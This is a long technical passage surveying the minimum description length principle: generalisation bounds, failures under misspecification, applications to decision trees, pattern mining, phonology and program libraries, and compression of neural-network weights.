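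The Occam bound for such a prompt is still loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token limit allows for about 550 bits, which gives a margin of 20 points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. A second experiment gives tighter guarantees by replacing the score the explorer sees with one bit per attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible records leading to the seventh improvement, so a record takes 24 bits to describe. On the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues obtained margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and fresh data fell within them. These explorers did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

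Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

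These prompts are short because pretraining has already given the reproducer much knowledge of machine learning. That knowledge is harmless if it is independent of the validation data, but a model that had memorised some of those data during pretraining could bypass the bottleneck. The result also concerns only overfitting to the validation set, so the final network can still have millions of weights and fit its training data arbitrarily closely.

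### If the list contains the truth

The Occam bound limits how badly a chosen classifier can do on new data. A stronger requirement is consistency, which means that the chosen model approaches the best one available as the data accumulate. In Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, the central quantity is the index of resolvability. Barron and Cover define it for a true distribution p as

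the minimum over q of L(q)/n + KL(p‖q),

where q runs over the distributions that have a description. This is the trade-off that Alice faced when she rounded the coin's bias. For a bias of 0.7, the description and the rounding waste together come to about 5 bits for 1,000 tosses and 10 bits for a million, so the index falls from 0.005 to 0.00001 bits per toss. Barron and Cover prove that the index bounds how fast the MDL estimate converges to the true distribution.

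The guarantee has weaknesses even when the model family is right. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) note that no single sample size is enough for every classification problem, because the speed of convergence depends on the code and the data source. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Hutter finds that the bound used to describe convergence speed is exponentially larger, and therefore weaker, for MDL predictions than for Bayesian mixtures.

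### When every model is wrong

If no distribution on the list comes close to the truth, MDL may never settle on the best of them. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem where this happens.

In this problem, a fair coin toss sets each label, and each classifier in an infinite list reads off its own single feature. Classifier 0 is wrong on 10% of examples, and each of the others is wrong on 22%. The others are all correct on the same 56% of examples, the easy ones, and each guesses independently on the remaining 44%.

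With 10,000 examples, naming classifier 0 takes a few bits, and specifying which 1,000 labels it gets wrong takes about 4,690 more. About 4,400 of the examples are hard, and one guessing classifier in 2^4,400 gets all of them right by luck. Because the list of classifiers is infinite, it contains such a classifier, and the number of the first one takes about 4,400 bits to write down. That classifier fits every label, so no corrections are needed. MDL selects it because its total description is shorter, but it mislabels 22% of new examples. More data don't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples. Bayesian classification fails in the same way. In the worst version of this construction, the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the selected one almost 36%.

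The code for the mistakes assumes that the label is the classifier's output, flipped with the same probability for every input. This is false for every classifier on the list, because the other features always hold further information about the label. If it were true for classifier 0, Bayesian inference would be certain to settle on that classifier eventually.

The Occam bound still holds here. The lucky classifier's description gets longer as the data grow, so its margin stays at about 39 points, while the margin of classifier 0 shrinks towards zero. A learner that picks the classifier with the lowest bound therefore eventually picks classifier 0. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule is consistent for every learning problem. The rule works because it weighs description length against errors differently from MDL.

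The example is contrived. It needs an infinite supply of classifiers whose code lengths grow slowly along the list, and the possible damage shrinks if they grow faster. But Zhu and Srebro have since worked out exactly how bad the worst case is. In their version, each bad classifier errs independently with probability q on every example. It fits n labels perfectly with probability (1 − q)^n, so naming the first one that does takes about −n log2(1 − q) bits. MDL prefers it as long as this is less than n · H(e), where e is the error of the best classifier and H(e) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin with bias e. The limiting value is

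q = 1 − 2^(−H(e)),

and no code or data source can push the eventual error higher. A best error of 10% can thus turn into 28%, and 1% into 5.4%. Minimising the training error alone is much worse, since its worst-case error approaches 100%.

### Giving the data less weight

Zhu and Srebro also study a repair that multiplies the length of the model's description by a factor λ. A fixed λ above 1 reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. If λ grows with the number of examples, n, but more slowly than n/log n, the error converges to that of the best classifier. The best growth rate for λ is roughly √n. For 60,000 examples and a best classifier with a 1,000-bit description, their formula gives a λ of about 8. If λ grows as fast as n, the learner's choice of model can stop depending on the data, and its error can approach 50%.

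This repair gives up part of MDL's appeal, because the weighted sum is no longer the length of any message and λ is a coefficient to tune. The ideal value of λ depends on the best classifier, which is unknown.

Multiplying the model term by λ is equivalent to multiplying the data term by η = 1/λ. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, apply this idea to ordinary regression. Half of their data points have a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus noise, and the other half lie exactly at the origin. The correct curve is a flat line, the simplest model available, and the points at the origin lie exactly on it. Even so, Bayesian averaging over polynomials of degree up to 50 badly overfits 100 such points. In the wider experiments, it shifts towards increasingly complex models as the sample grows. Without the points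 at the origin, it does very well.

Each polynomial assumes the same noise level at every position, but the real noise vanishes at the origin. An average over many wiggly curves can imitate this, because the curves agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere. The average can then give the data a shorter code than any single polynomial, even though the individual curves are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It is harmless when only compression matters, but it leads to poor predictions of the height.

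Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It tries several values and, for each, goes through the points in order. At every step, it uses the earlier points, with their influence reduced by η, to calculate a probability for each curve. It then computes the code length of the next point under each curve separately, averages these lengths and adds the result to a running total. It chooses the η with the smallest total. Ordinary Bayesian scoring would average the curves' predictions before computing the code length, which would lower the total when the curves disagree, and this disagreement produces hypercompression. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

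*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that, with a small enough η, generalized Bayesian inference gives the same result as standard Bayesian inference with a different model that does contain the truth. Barron and Cover's consistency theorems give an older reason to reduce the weight of the data. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that these theorems hold for any η below 1 but need further assumptions when η is exactly 1. Their own evidence comes from simulations, and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem.

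### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The proof of the Occam bound holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives short codewords to bizarre classifiers and long ones to straight lines. Pedro Domingos made this point in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999). On this view, the protection against overfitting comes from limiting the candidates to a few before seeing the data, and those few can be complicated. A short description doesn't cause good predictions, and whether a description is short depends on the language it is written in.

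The description-length bound sets an upper limit on error, so it doesn't imply that the shorter of two classifiers that fit the data equally well will predict better. Image classifiers with millions of weights can predict well even though the bound computed from their raw weights is useless.

The MDL reply is that some language can give a short description to any one set of labels, but no language can do so for most sets. As with coin tosses, only a tiny share of the ways to put one of two labels on each of 60,000 images can have a description of 1,000 bits or less in any one language. If the language doesn't suit the problem, the true labels will almost certainly not be among these, and the total description will stay near the 60,000 bits needed to list the labels directly. A short description that fits is therefore evidence that the language suits the problem, provided the language was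 fixed beforehand.

Grünwald adds that preferring simple models is a strategy for learning from limited data and doesn't assume that the world is simple. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.505, the fair-coin model is false, but its estimate is off by only 0.005. The observed share of heads is typically off by about 0.016 after 1,000 tosses and by 0.005 after 10,000. With fewer than 10,000 tosses, the fair-coin model therefore predicts better on average, even though it is false.

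## Where MDL works well: trees, patterns, grammars and programs

A short description that fits the data is evidence that its language suits the problem, but someone has to supply the language. People already have languages for decision trees, lists of patterns, grammars and programs. They write these models as lists of discrete parts, so counting the bits is fairly easy. A computer can also add or remove one part and compare the length of the complete description before and after.

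### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an object through a series of questions about it. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the object's class. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) build such trees by solving a version of Alice and Bob's problem. Alice and Bob both have a table that lists the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for 14 Saturday mornings. Only Alice knows which nine suited some unspecified activity. She can send Bob a yes or no for each morning, which takes 14 bits, or she can send a tree and a list of exceptions, the mornings the tree gets wrong.

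The code for the tree uses one bit to mark each node as a question or a leaf. Choosing the first question from four attributes takes 2 bits, and later questions take less because fewer attributes remain. Each leaf takes one more bit for its class. Alice then sends the number of exceptions at each leaf and which mornings they are.

The smallest tree is a single leaf that labels every morning suitable, with five exceptions among the 14 mornings. Encoding the number of exceptions takes 3 bits, and identifying which mornings they are takes another 11, because there are 2,002 ways to pick five from 14. A question about humidity divides the mornings into two groups of seven, with three exceptions in one and one in the other. This shortens the encoding of the exceptions by 2 bits but lengthens the encoding of the tree by 5. A tree with questions about outlook, humidity and wind makes no errors,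 though Alice still needs 5.6 bits to tell Bob that each leaf has no exceptions.

| Message | Tree | Exceptions | Total for 14 mornings | Total if each morning occurs twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels sent directly | – | – | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| Single leaf | 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 29.6 |
| Humidity only | 7.0 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 31.1 |
| Three questions | 18.2 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 27.7 |

With 14 mornings, describing any question adds more to the message than the question saves, and Quinlan and Rivest conclude that it is best to guess "suitable" every time. With twice as much data showing the same pattern, the perfect tree gives the shortest message. Minimising errors alone would select the perfect tree in both cases.

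There are too many possible trees to compare, so the program searches in two phases. It first keeps splitting leaves, choosing the question that gives the smallest total message length, even if that total rises. It stops when the tree is perfect or cannot grow further. It then works back from the bottom and removes any question whose removal shortens the message. Growing the tree too far at first helps the program find attributes that are useful only in combination.

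Quinlan and Rivest compared their MDL trees with those built by C4, an established tree-building program, on six datasets, using a third of each for testing. The MDL trees made fewer errors on only one dataset and were behind by at most 1.3 percentage points on three others. They did clearly worse on the remaining two, with error rates of 17.9% against 13.6% and 20.5% against 14.9%. On the first of those two, the MDL tree had 15 leaves, while C4's trees averaged about 63.

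Quinlan and Rivest suspected that their code was inefficient. If a code uses more bits than necessary to describe trees, each question adds too much to the description length, and the chosen trees are too small. When they counted the exception bits twice, the error rates on the two difficult datasets fell to 11.5% and 13.5%, below C4's, but they had little theory to justify this. Their change is the opposite of Zhu and Srebro's repair, which gives more weight to the model's description. If the right weight can be above or below 1, someone has to find it by testing, which MDL was supposed to make unnecessary.

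The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. It requires growing several sets of trees, whereas MDL can prune a single tree grown from all the data. In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) compared the accuracy of MDL and testing on held-out data for problems with yes-or-no answers, and found neither consistently better. They also described two types of problem and proved that any method based on a complexity penalty must do badly on at least one of them, while testing on held-out data gives good results on both.

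Another weakness of MDL is that it chooses a single tree. Buntine (1991), in *Learning Classification Trees*, averaged the predictions of many trees, weighted by their probability. This full Bayesian method was consistently at least as accurate as a minimum-encoding method and the standard tree-building programs C4 and CART. Mixture codes have a similar advantage over two-part codes. However, averaging no longer gives the user one small tree to read.

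### Patterns in records

The goal of pattern mining is a readable model. A shop, for example, might want to know which products its customers buy together. The traditional method lists every set of items that occurs more often than some threshold. With a high threshold, it returns only what the shop already knows, but with a low one it can return more patterns than there are records, most of them variations on one another.

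*KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2010) looks for the set of patterns that compresses the records best. Its model is a code table, which lists sets of items and gives each a codeword. Sets used more often to encode the records get shorter codewords. The table always includes each item on its own, so it can encode any record.

Suppose that five of eight shopping baskets contain A, B and C, one contains A and B, one contains only A and one contains only B. With a table of single items, the table and the encoded baskets take 39 bits together. Adding the sets ABC and AB to the table reduces this to 33. Removing AB again makes the encoded baskets half a bit longer but the table about 7 bits shorter, for a total of 26. AB is frequent, occurring in six of the eight baskets, but ABC already covers five of those.

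Krimp, the search algorithm, starts with the single items and goes through a list of candidate sets, the most frequent first. It keeps a candidate if doing so shortens the total, and then checks whether any earlier entries have become redundant. In a dataset describing 8,124 mushrooms, 5.5 billion sets of attributes occur at least once. Krimp kept 442 of them, which compressed the data to 21% of their length under the single-item table. This took less than four hours.

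To test whether the chosen patterns reflected real structure, Vreeken and colleagues shuffled items between records while keeping each record's size and each item's frequency the same. On a dataset of nursery school applications, Krimp compressed the original to 45.5% of the baseline but the shuffled versions only to 77.5% on average.

Vreeken and colleagues also used Krimp as a classifier, with a separate code table for each class. A new record is assigned to the class whose table gives it the shortest code. Average accuracy over 19 datasets was 84.5%, the same as for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and 2.5 points below C4.5, C4's successor. This result depended on cross-validation as well as description length, because the search saved tables at many stages and they reported the combination with the highest cross-validated accuracy.

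Krimp considers each candidate only once, so it can reject a set that would have been useful later. *Slim*, by Smets and Vreeken, describes a successor of the same name that needs no list of candidates. It joins pairs of entries from the current table, estimates how many bits each combination would save and tries the most promising first. On large, dense datasets, Slim compressed much better than Krimp while testing far fewer candidates.

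*FedSLIM* (Khalil, Tawfik and Spruit, 2026) adapts Slim to records that several institutions, such as hospitals, cannot pool. Each institution counts how often it would use a pattern, and a server adds up the counts to find how the pattern would change the total description length. With the mushroom data divided among ten participants, the resulting table compressed the records to 18.7% of the baseline, compared with 18.5% for Slim on the pooled data. But the patterns were often different. The overlap with a table from pooled data was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 means identical tables.

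Vreeken and colleagues had found something similar on five datasets. When they barred Krimp from the patterns it had originally chosen, it found others that compressed the data almost as well, losing at most 0.6 percentage points. A short description can therefore be a good summary without being the only good one, so an analyst should be cautious about treating any single pattern in it as a discovery.

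The same approach works for events in time. *Seqret* (Siji, Cüppers and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules of the form "after X, Y often follows". Whenever X occurs, the code records whether Y follows, after what delay and with what interruptions. A rule is therefore worth including if it saves more bits in encoding the later events than these records and its own description use. The search starts with single events, extends rules with events that occur nearby more often than chance predicts, and accepts a change only if it saves at least 5 bits.

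In one person's activity log, Seqret found 95 patterns and rules, while a frequency-based method returned about 2 million. In records of chess games, it found the common opening in which both sides advance the king's pawn two squares, along with 12 rules for how play continues. Chance patterns can still pass the 5-bit threshold. A single code fixed in advance has at most a 1 in 32 chance of saving 5 bits by luck, but the search tries many codes, which gives luck more opportunities. In 60 tests on random sequences, Seqret correctly found nothing in 51 and reported one rule in each of the other nine.

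### Grammars and sound patterns

A child who learns a language also has to find rules in a stream of examples. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) links this problem to Noam Chomsky's argument that a theory of language acquisition needs an evaluation measure, a way of choosing between grammars. MDL counts both a grammar's length and its fit to the examples. Counting only length would favour a tiny grammar that allows any sequence of sounds, and counting only fit would favour a list of everything the child has heard. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) lists work from the 1990s onwards that used MDL to divide unsegmented text into words, and words into meaningful parts.

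*On Evaluation Metrics in Optimality Theory* (Rasin and Katzir, 2016) applies MDL to phonology, the study of sound patterns. The learner receives only words as people pronounce them, and must work out a mental dictionary and a grammar that turns its entries into speech. For example, English speakers know that the puff of air after the first sound of "cat" is predictable, and French speakers know that they may drop the final l of *table* but not of *parle*.

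A rough count shows how code lengths can lead to the French rule. Suppose each sound takes 5 bits. Listing a second pronunciation of *table* without the l takes three sounds and an end marker, or 20 bits. If a rule that makes l optional after consonants like b takes 40 bits, it saves space once the dictionary contains three such words. In either case, the learner also needs about one bit each time to specify which pronunciation occurred. A rule that made every final l optional would be shorter, but it would require extra bits at every *parle* to specify that the l was still there. With enough examples, these bits outweigh the saving, so the learner can choose the narrower rule without being told that *parle* without its l is wrong.

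Rasin and Katzir search by simulated annealing. The program makes random changes to the dictionary and the grammar and keeps those that shorten the total description length. It also accepts some that lengthen it, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape dead ends. In *Approaching Explanatory Adequacy in Phonology Using Minimum Description Length*, Rasin, Berger and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to ordered rules, including cases where a later rule hides the conditions that triggered an earlier one.

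These experiments used small corpora built to contain the patterns in question. They show that the objective can favour the grammar a linguist would write, but they don't show that the search would work on the speech a child hears. Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022) came closer to real languages in *Synthesizing Theories of Human Language with Bayesian Program Induction*. They treated phonological rules as short programs and searched for them in 70 datasets from 58 languages, although these were textbook problems rather than recordings of speech.

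### Libraries of programs

A program's length depends on which functions its programming language already includes. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) extends its own language with a library of functions. Given a set of tasks, it searches for a library that minimises the total length of the library and the programs that use it to solve the tasks.

Suppose ten programs all contain the same sequence of six instructions, and each instruction is one of 16, so it takes 4 bits. The ten copies take 240 bits. Storing the sequence once in the library takes 24 bits, and each program can then call it as a seventeenth instruction, which takes 4.1 bits per call. The total falls to 65 bits, although every other instruction becomes slightly longer. A function that only one program uses would not be worth storing.

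Compression also speeds up the search, because DreamCoder tries probable programs, which have short codes, before improbable ones. Shortening a solution's code by 20 bits lets DreamCoder find it after trying about a millionth as many programs. In one run, the system built up a library that let it sort a list with a short program. Written in the original instructions, the same program would have needed 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

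DreamCoder alternates between solving tasks, rewriting the solutions to find shared functions, and training a neural network to predict which functions a new task needs. On text-editing problems from a program synthesis competition, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. The competition's best program had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same resources.

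Language models now do much of the search for programs. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to propose programs and a separate algorithm to find the functions that compressed them best. The language model also gave these functions readable names and descriptions, which made them easier for it to reuse. The system solved more tasks than DreamCoder in all three areas tested.

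*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary software. A language model proposes several ways to move shared code into a library, and the system chooses between them by description length. In a study with human judges, description length matched people's preferences better than the other measures the researchers tried. It is calculated from a language model's probabilities, so it assumes that Alice and Bob both already have that model.

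Asking a language model to build a library does not ensure that it will reuse what it stores. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a system that stores lemmas while proving theorems. They found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned, and its advantage over prompting the language model alone disappeared once they accounted for the computation used. An MDL objective would have counted the length of every stored lemma, so the system would have kept only those that shortened later proofs by more than that length.

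Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, train a neural network that must also learn the basic instructions. It takes pairs of observations from before and after a change, and explains each pair as a sequence of learned operations, such as a move followed by a rotation. To choose the number of steps k, it minimises the reconstruction error multiplied by λ^k, where λ is greater than 1. This favours short explanations, but it is only loosely an MDL objective, because the researchers set λ themselves and the formula doesn't count the bits needed to describe the operations.

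### What the searches depend on

In these cases, the dataset is small enough that the length of the model still affects which model is chosen. A single question, pattern, rule or function can also save many bits. The program can recalculate the total description length after each change, so it doesn't need a smooth objective with a gradient to follow.

None of these searches guarantees the shortest description. Galbrun explains that the space of possible pattern sets is typically enormous and rarely has a structure that would let an algorithm rule out most of it. Researchers therefore rely on heuristics, and a disappointing result may come from the search, the code or the principle itself. In the phonology experiments, researchers can test whether the search is at fault by writing down the grammar they expect and comparing its description length with that of the grammar the search found.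 If the expected grammar has the shorter description, the search has failed. Otherwise, the problem lies in the code or the principle.

The choice of code is also partly subjective. Galbrun notes that the designer of a two-part code can make uninteresting patterns take more bits to encode, which is useful but invites the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale".

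## Describing a network's weights in few bits

Trees and grammars consist of discrete parts, but a neural network consists of numbers, which software usually stores in 32 bits each. At that rate, Alice needs 32 million bits to send Bob a network with a million weights. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and she can send their labels without a model in 166,000 bits. As Blier and Ollivier point out, the network takes about 200 times as many bits as the labels it is meant to compress.

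Even if the network predicts every label perfectly, Alice saves bits on these labels only if she can describe it in less than 0.17 bits per weight. Rounding each weight doesn't save enough. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites language models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Three values take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight, so a million such weights still take more than nine times as many bits as the labels. Most of the weights must therefore take almost no bits.

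### Pruning and quantisation

Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, wanted to fit image classifiers onto phones. One of their test networks, LeNet-300-100, classifies MNIST digits with 266,000 weights. They first pruned it by removing every weight close to zero and retraining the rest, which left 8% of the weights. They then quantised the remaining weights, restricting them to a small set of values. To do this, they grouped each layer's weights into 64 clusters and gave all the weights in a cluster the same value, so 6 bits were enough to identify a weight's cluster. Further training adjusted the shared values. Finally, they used a Huffman code to give the most common clusters the shortest codewords.

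Alice must also tell Bob where the surviving weights belong, so she sends the gap between each one and the next. In the largest layer, a surviving weight takes 4.4 bits for its value and 3.7 for its position. The whole network shrank from 1,070 to 27 kilobytes, and its test error fell from 1.64% to 1.58%.

Compressing a network to 27 kilobytes is excellent for use on a phone, but that is about 216,000 bits, more than the 199,000 needed to encode the MNIST labels without a model. Han and colleagues also reduced AlexNet, a larger classifier, from 240 to 6.9 megabytes. That is still 55 million bits, compared with about 12 million for its 1.2 million training labels.

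### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, instead limited which networks training could reach. In their method, Alice and Bob use a shared seed to generate the same random starting weights θ₀ and the same d random directions in weight space. Training adjusts only d coordinates z, and the network's weights are

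θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where the columns of the matrix P are the random directions. Alice sends the seed and the d coordinates, and Bob reconstructs every weight.

A toy problem shows why so few numbers can be enough. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights in ten groups, and the weights in each group need only add up to a given total. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of equally good solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost certainly intersect this set, much as a random line in ordinary space almost certainly intersects a given plane. Li and colleagues call the smallest subspace dimension at which solutions appear the intrinsic dimension.

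For an MNIST network with 199,210 weights, 750 coordinates were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. At 32 bits each, the coordinates take 24,000 bits, while the weights would take 6.4 million. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by up to a factor of 24, Li and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights therefore add very little to the description under this code, whereas the formula (k/2) log2 n adds (1/2) log2 n bits for each one.

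These figures leave out the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. Blier and Ollivier converted the smallest intrinsic dimensions into code lengths and got 9,280 bits for MNIST, at 90% accuracy, and 92,800 bits for CIFAR-10, at 70%. If the networks reach these accuracies on the training images too, listing the mistakes and the correct labels takes roughly another 47,000 bits for MNIST and 92,000 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST total is then about 56,000 bits, far below the 199,000 needed to encode the labels without a model. The CIFAR-10 total is about 184,000 bits, which is more than its labels take without a model.

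Rounding the coordinates helps. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted the d coordinates to L shared values and learned both together. They then used arithmetic coding, which, unlike Huffman coding, can spend a fraction of a bit on a symbol. If H is the entropy of the values in bits per coordinate, the description takes at most

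⌈d · H⌉ + L · (16 + ⌈log2 d⌉) + 2 bits.

The middle term covers the shared values, at 16 bits each, and how often each one occurs. With 1,000 coordinates, eight values and an entropy of 2.5 bits, the total is 2,710 bits. The best MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, compared with 6.23 kilobytes in earlier work. From this length, Lotfi and colleagues derived a guarantee that the network mislabels at most 11.6% of new digits. For CIFAR-10, the guarantee was weaker, at 58.2%.

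The description length also depended on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which exploits the arrangement of pixels, had a shorter description than a fully connected network with the same number of weights. It lost this advantage when the researchers shuffled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, small subspaces could not fit them, and large ones took more bits than the labels themselves. The code still favours networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to predict better. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a better way of compressing weights might favour larger networks instead.

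The measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the optimiser. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that a subspace may contain a solution that training fails to find, for example because of a poor learning rate. In its experiments, pruned and retrained networks often needed fewer weights than random subspaces needed coordinates, though Alice would also have to send the positions of those weights. Random subspaces can still give large savings. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks with 480 weights reached the same final loss with ten coordinates, but took longer to train.

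### Penalising the number of active weights

An L0 penalty builds pruning into the training objective, which becomes the loss plus λ times the number of nonzero weights. If λ is the number of bits per nonzero weight, this is roughly the length of a two-part code, but without the bits needed to record which weights are nonzero. AIC and BIC correspond to particular choices of λ. Gradient descent can't minimise the number of nonzero weights directly, because that number stays constant as a weight shrinks and drops only when the weight reaches zero.

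Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solve this by multiplying each weight by a random gate. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 from an adjustable distribution, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The gate is therefore often exactly 0 (closed), but the probability of this changes smoothly as training adjusts the distribution. The penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates, which has a gradient. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, it doesn't push the remaining weights towards zero.

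*Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* (Barth and von Petersenn, 2025) had more success with a simpler substitute for the count of nonzero weights. It penalises the sum of 1 − e^(−β|w|) over all weights w, where each term is 0 for a zero weight and close to 1 for a large one. With this penalty, a 308-million-weight transformer, the standard architecture for language models, gave a total description length of 61 megabytes for 300 megabytes of Wikipedia text, including the network itself. Without the penalty, the total was 1,270 megabytes. The general-purpose compressor LZMA2 reduced the same text to 241 megabytes.

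But most of this gain came from the smaller network. An ordinary transformer with 4 million weights brought the total to 70 megabytes. With 6,160 megabytes of text, the total was 973 megabytes with the penalty and 1,080 with the best ordinary transformer. Barth and von Petersenn acknowledge that counting weights ignores symmetries and repeated patterns among the weights, which a better code could exploit.

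Many current uses of these gates follow MDL less closely. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses them to make models of materials easier to interpret, and a coefficient controls how many weights remain. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) counts active terms in a similar way but describes its objective as an MDL-motivated regulariser, not a complete code.

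### A shared prior that forms clusters

Counting the active weights assumes that each takes the same number of bits to describe. In 1992, Nowlan and Hinton proposed a prior made of several bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture, under which a weight takes few bits if it lies near the centre of a curve. Training adjusts the curves and the weights together, so the weights gather around the centres while the centres move to values that suit the predictions.

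Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, used this prior to retrain networks that had already learned their task. They started with 17 curves and fixed one at zero with 99.9% of the prior probability, so that most weights would become zero. After retraining, they replaced each weight with the centre of its curve. This made LeNet-300-100 64 times smaller, while its accuracy fell only from 98.11% to 98.06%. Its weights then took about 133,000 bits. Listing the MNIST labels directly takes about 199,000 bits, so the network gives a shorter description only if correcting its mistakes takes fewer than about 66,000.

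Training did not minimise this total, because Ullrich and colleagues multiplied the weights' term in the objective by 0.005. They also found that the curves could narrow into spikes too early and trap weights at poor values. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) later used Gaussian mixtures in a description-length objective for transformers.

### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

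A penalty based on the size or number of weights does not measure how precisely Alice must state them. In principle, a single weight between 0 and 0.001 could hold all the CIFAR-10 labels in its digits. Either penalty would be small, because the weight's square is tiny and it counts as only one active weight, but Alice would need at least 166,000 bits to send it. Ordinary 32-bit storage rules out this case, though a network can still spread information over the digits of many small weights.

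In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp observed that stating every weight to the same precision wastes bits, because some weights barely affect the predictions. Their method replaces each weight with a bell curve Q, whose centre and width both change during training. A wide curve means that the weight's exact value hardly matters.

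Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally probable under the prior, and 64 of them work equally well. Naming one value takes 10 bits, but Alice can use her choice among the 64 to carry 6 bits of some other message. After decoding the labels, Bob has all the training data, so he can repeat Alice's training run and find the 64 values she chose from. He can then recover the 6 extra bits from the value she picked. The weight has therefore taken only 10 − 6 = 4 bits, and the bits-back argument is named after the 6 bits recovered.

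For continuous weights, let Alice and Bob agree on a prior P and a very fine rounding step t. The net cost of a weight w is

(−log2 P(w) − log2 t) − (−log2 Q(w) − log2 t) = log2( Q(w)/P(w) ).

The rounding step cancels, so the weight can be as precise as Alice likes. Averaged over Q, the cost is the KL divergence from Q to P. Adding the expected cost of the labels gives the length of the variational code:

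KL(Q‖P) + the average of −log2 P(D|w) over weights drawn from Q.

The second term is the usual loss for a network with noisy weights. Widening a curve during training reduces the first term but adds noise, so the curve can widen until the noise raises the second term by more than the first falls.

If Q has centre μ and standard deviation s, and P is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the divergence for one weight is

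log2(σ/s) + (s² + μ² − σ²) / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

With σ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the weight takes 6.1 bits if the predictions require a precision of s = 0.01, and 0.64 bits if s = 0.5 is good enough. Each further halving of a small s adds about one bit, so a weight whose digits encoded thousands of labels would take correspondingly many bits. But even at 0.64 bits each, a million weights would take nearly four times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels, so most curves must stay very close to the prior.

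Hinton and van Camp tested their method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. They had 105 training examples for a network with 521 weights, and used an adjustable mixture of five bell curves as the prior. They measured squared error on 420 other molecules as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average. Without any penalty, this relative error was 0.967, hardly better than guessing the average. An ordinary penalty on squared weights reduced it to 0.317, and their method reduced it to 0.286.

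The comparison is less favourable than it looks. A penalised linear model reached 0.291, although its penalty had been tuned on the test data. Hinton and van Camp also did not count the bits needed to describe the prior, which had about 15 adjustable parameters.

In Hinton and van Camp's experiment, the network with the shortest total description was useless. All its weights except the output bias were equal, and it predicted roughly the average for every molecule. Hinton and van Camp called this a "serious embarrassment" for either MDL or their way of describing weights. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly settled on this kind of network. They avoided this by counting only 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually raising the share to 100%, which led training to a better network at a local minimum of the objective.

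### From a small network to a general method

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In 2011, Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* removed this restriction by estimating the expected error from random samples of the weights. At each step, the program draws weights from Q, calculates the ordinary gradient and uses it to adjust the centres and widths. The method works for most networks that gradient descent can train.

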